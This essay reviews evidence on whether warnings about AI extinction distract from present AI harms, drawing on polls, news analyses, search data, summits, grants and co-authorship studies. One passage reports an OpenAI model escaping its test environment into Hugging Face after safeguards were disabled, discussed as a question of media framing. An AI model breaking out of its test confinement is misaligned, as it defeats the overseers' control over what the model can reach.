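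Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, called extinction claims overblown in an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies gain control over the rules that are supposed to restrain them. According to Gebru, technology leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws.

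*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, by the science writer Philip Ball (2026), is mostly about the news media and legislation. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but complains that journalists did not ask how Hubinger arrived at his figure. He also repeats a point from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, warning that existential claims may, intentionally or not, create a "smokescreen" for dangers that need urgent legislation, such as fraud and deepfakes.

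Ball also argues that stories about rogue AI shift responsibility from the company to the machine. During a security test, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face, and many news reports described it as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Such stories could lead readers to blame the wrong party without making them worry any less about the incident. The experiments did not test for this. Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI might cause and how serious it would be, and none of the outcomes they list concerns who is responsible.

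In October, Ball broadened the complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that society had let the AI industry "set the terms of debate", and that journalists and politicians were poorly equipped to question what technologists told them. His claim is about whose expertise counts, one of the questions the anthropomorphism review leaves open.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the most direct claim about attention. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that he fears nobody will be able to discuss anything else if the panic is all about extinction. He said people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that he had "1,000 other things" to worry about that were already going to happen. His main example was employment, where he wants governments to encourage companies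 to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

Mollick doesn't mention Hoes and Gilardi's experiments in the interview, and Lennard, Marcus and Ball don't cite them when making their charges. The omission is more of a problem for Mollick, because his claim is partly about the public. But the experiments don't refute him, because a person can stay worried about losing their job while every conversation about AI turns to extinction. Similarly, people in Britain stayed worried about the climate during the pandemic while tweeting about it less.

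## Evidence from surveys, news coverage, policy, funding and research

Hoes and Gilardi did not examine news coverage, law-making, funding or research. Data exists on all four, but most of it describes a single moment or combines several years, so it cannot show change over time. To show displacement, researchers would have to find that attention to immediate harms fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, because attention to extinction rose.

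### Surveys and message tests

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about each of 16 possible AI problems from 0 to 4. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job loss. Bias and discrimination ranked tenth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain and might harm humanity, ranked thirteenth.

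Hoes and Gilardi never asked how concerned people were, so this ranking is more direct evidence that some present harms worry the public more than extinction does. But the order is reliable only at the top, where the first three concerns stood clearly above the bottom twelve. Many neighboring concerns further down could easily swap places in another sample. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", which is closer to existential risk than to any present harm, came seventh, ahead of bias.

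Ratings for every pair of concerns were also positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People who worried more about superintelligence tended to worry more about bias and misinformation too. If everyone had the same fixed amount of worry and divided it differently, some of those correlations should have been negative. But some people may give high ratings to everything, and a comparison between people cannot show whether one person's concern about bias changes once they start to fear superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi's random assignment is much better suited to testing that.

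The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, tested which messages might move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 1,063 Americans surveyed on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey included 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and each time picked the most and least compelling.

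Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the abstract, this held "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method forced respondents to choose, so some theme had to come last even if they found all six compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared how well the messages persuade, but did not test whether seeing one about extinction weakens the response to one about jobs. The weak mobilization they found from extinction messages still counts against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which extinction campaigns take volunteers and signatures that would have gone to other campaigns. People who don't respond to a message are unlikely to abandon another cause for it.

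Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because this could build public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. If campaigners follow that advice, fear of extinction will bring more attention to some immediate harms, though perhaps not to the ones the AI ethics camp cares about most. Inequality also did poorly in the test, and bias was not among the themes.

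Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. The share expecting more harm had barely changed since March, although extinction warnings had since reached a much larger audience.

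This rough before-and-after comparison shows no sign of distraction. But respondents had to weigh harms against benefits, and other events could have hidden an effect. For example, news of layoffs might have raised concern about daily life while extinction warnings lowered it.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) or autonomous AI agents doing so (33 percent). The answers don't show whether people worry more about present harms or extinction, because the first group includes someone who uses AI to design a pathogen, which is one of the two standard routes to extinction. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a later poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. That result is even harder to interpret in these terms, because those people could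 have had either kind of risk in mind.

A political split in the trend could allow a better test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms, liberals' concern about bias or job loss should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same years. The extinction figures alone can't show whether it did.

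### News coverage and searches

Stories about extinction did not take up much space in a sample of English-language news from 27 countries, which suggests that they did not crowd out stories about present harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize and classify the negative effects of AI each reported. They found such effects in 16,312 articles.

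| Category of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or sexual material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several risks. Existential risk ranks fifth of the six categories, but the researchers started with 12 and dropped the six that GPT-4o identified least reliably. They also had to leave out most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls.

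A bigger problem with using the table to test the distraction hypothesis is that it pools almost three years of articles. An average of 7 percent could hide several weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction led the news. The table also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside. Researchers could run a real test by sorting the articles by month, if they looked at the number of stories about present harms as well as their share. If newspapers add ten stories about extinction and cut nothing, the share of stories about bias falls even though their number doesn't change.

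The same team's six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" in 20.0 percent of American articles and socioeconomic and environmental risks in 37.3 percent. The first category also includes chatbots with weak safeguards, so the 20 percent figure does not measure extinction coverage. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about such failures, and right-leaning outlets about catastrophe. The study is not independent confirmation, because it uses the same news database and covers the same period.

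The late-2023 forum analysis that Swoboda and colleagues rely on was the first attempt to check the distraction hypothesis against data. Its author, who works in AI governance and leans towards the AI safety camp, examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and compared AI with environmentalism. The author did not intend any of these five kinds of evidence to be conclusive on its own.

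The author analyzed the searches with a simple causal model. It assumes that interest in a present harm, or in someone who works on it, depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other causes unrelated to one another. If that is right, any association between interest in existential risk and interest in the harm that remains after adjusting for general interest in AI is the effect of the former on the latter. The estimates are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic typically vary. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3.

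Only four of the 14 estimates were clearly different from zero. Two were increases, for the Algorithmic Justice League and the industry critic Emily Bender, and two were decreases, for copyright and "AI ethics". Extinction talk may have brought attention to some critics, perhaps because journalists asked them for a response, but not to the harms they work on. This reading is speculative and rests on a few weak effects. It also doesn't fit well with the estimate for "algorithmic bias", which rose by 0.2 and narrowly missed significance.

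The author concedes that the model is wrong, because it probably leaves out causes that affect both kinds of search. For example, if novelists sued AI companies just as news about extinction was fading, searches about copyright would rise while searches about extinction fell. This would look like distraction even if neither had affected the other. The only fairly clear sign of distraction was in searches about copyright, yet those searches rose by 1.3 standard deviations after extinction entered the news in 2023.

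Trippenbach and colleagues looked at searches over a longer period and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Reports of this present harm appear to have raised public interest in regulation, which years of extinction warnings had not done. The warnings can hardly have reduced interest in regulation, because there was so little to reduce.

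### Laws and summits

The forum analysis also found that lawmakers were addressing present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more speculative dangers, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

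This rules out the crudest version of the claim, that politicians who hear about extinction ignore everything else. It does not show that they did as much about present harms as they would have without the warnings. A few months of bills provide no baseline, and introducing a bill takes little effort. Committee hearings and floor votes are scarcer, so competition between extinction and present harms should appear there first. A stronger test would count bills by subject over several years, before and after the spring of 2023, and separate those that became law from those that did not.

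The UK's AI Safety Summit, held the same week the executive order was signed, is better evidence for the critics. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The organizers said they did not want to play down bias or misinformation, but thought domestic law and existing international processes could handle them better. That division of work is reasonable as long as those laws and processes do address these problems.

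In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the UK summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks among rich democracies about AI rules, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophe. In their view, this tended to "draw attention away from very pressing social and ethical challenges". They call the result a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and those on official agendas.

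To close the gap, they reviewed 167 papers, most of them academic articles and preprints, and sorted the harms they found to individuals, societies and the natural environment into 14 categories. The review is good evidence that researchers had described a wide range of harms by 2023, which is half of their argument. The other half is about governments, and they support it with examples and other critics' work, not with a systematic analysis of summit programs, communiqués or laws. The count of roundtables at the UK summit is more direct evidence for their view than anything in their own data.

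Even a complete analysis of the agendas would not show why some harms were left out. A summit might leave out underpaid data workers because extinction took up the time, or because the governments and companies attending never wanted to discuss labor. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper on how ideas about AI risk shape government priorities, describes three competing groups: those who warn of extinction, those who stress present harms, and accelerationists, who see regulation as a threat to innovation and national advantage. A government that neglects biased algorithms may be listening to the accelerationists rather than to those who warn of extinction.

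*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, describes longer-term risks, such as concentrated power and dependence on foreign infrastructure, as less visible in policy discussion than nearer-term ones. These are not extinction risks, but they suggest that which dangers are overlooked varies from place to place. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues were writing about initiatives in the global north, where their argument is strongest.

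### Grants for work on immediate harms

Buolamwini had warned that resources would move away from existing harms, but the forum analysis found that her own organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, received more funding. The Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long.

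So extinction warnings did not cause funding for the best-known ethics groups to collapse in 2023, though a more gradual effect would be hard to see in these figures. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, and Ford may have decided on much of the August funding before the warnings began. Prominent groups might also benefit from a public argument in which they are the leading voices, while smaller groups lose out. Both of Ford's 2023 grants have since ended, and its later grants would be better evidence of any lasting effect.

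Ford and MacArthur were major funders of the AI ethics camp, while much of the AI safety camp's money came from donors such as Open Philanthropy, which had long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. Money that Open Philanthropy gives to safety research does not come out of Ford's budget for ethics. The two camps are more likely to compete for government research money, or for new donors who have not yet chosen a side. If the two coalitions often benefit from each other's efforts, as Arvind Narayanan thinks, such donors could be good for both, but the grants are not enough to confirm that either.

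### What researchers work on

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work with others in their own camp. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp.

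The camps may be less separate than this sounds. Of the 4,564 authors on the map, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields in their papers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network and not from the divide.

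Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's ideas. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, and used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other camp but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. The attacks came disproportionately from ethics papers, which fits Häggström's impression that the ethics side was telling the safety side to step back.

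Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure whether an omission is deliberate. A paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field, and a paper on measuring bias in hiring software has no particular reason to mention extinction. Specialists in most sciences ignore neighboring subjects without any hostility, so the 95.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how the camps regard each other.

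How closely safety and ethics researchers collaborate is weak evidence about distraction, because two groups can work apart while both grow, or work closely together while one takes the other's funding and students. Roytburg and Miller explain the distraction argument in their background section and suggest that it helps to keep the camps apart, but they explicitly decline to judge whether it is true. They counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. These nearly equal totals don't settle the matter either, because the balance depends on which conferences they chose, and they left out preprints, where a lot of safety research appears.

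A study would need to follow researchers over time to detect diversion. Someone who left fairness research to work on extinction would have a mixed publication record, but so would someone who moved the other way or had always done both. The most important losses might not appear in publication records at all. A student who would have studied biased algorithms, but chose AI safety after reading about extinction in 2023, would have no ethics papers to count.
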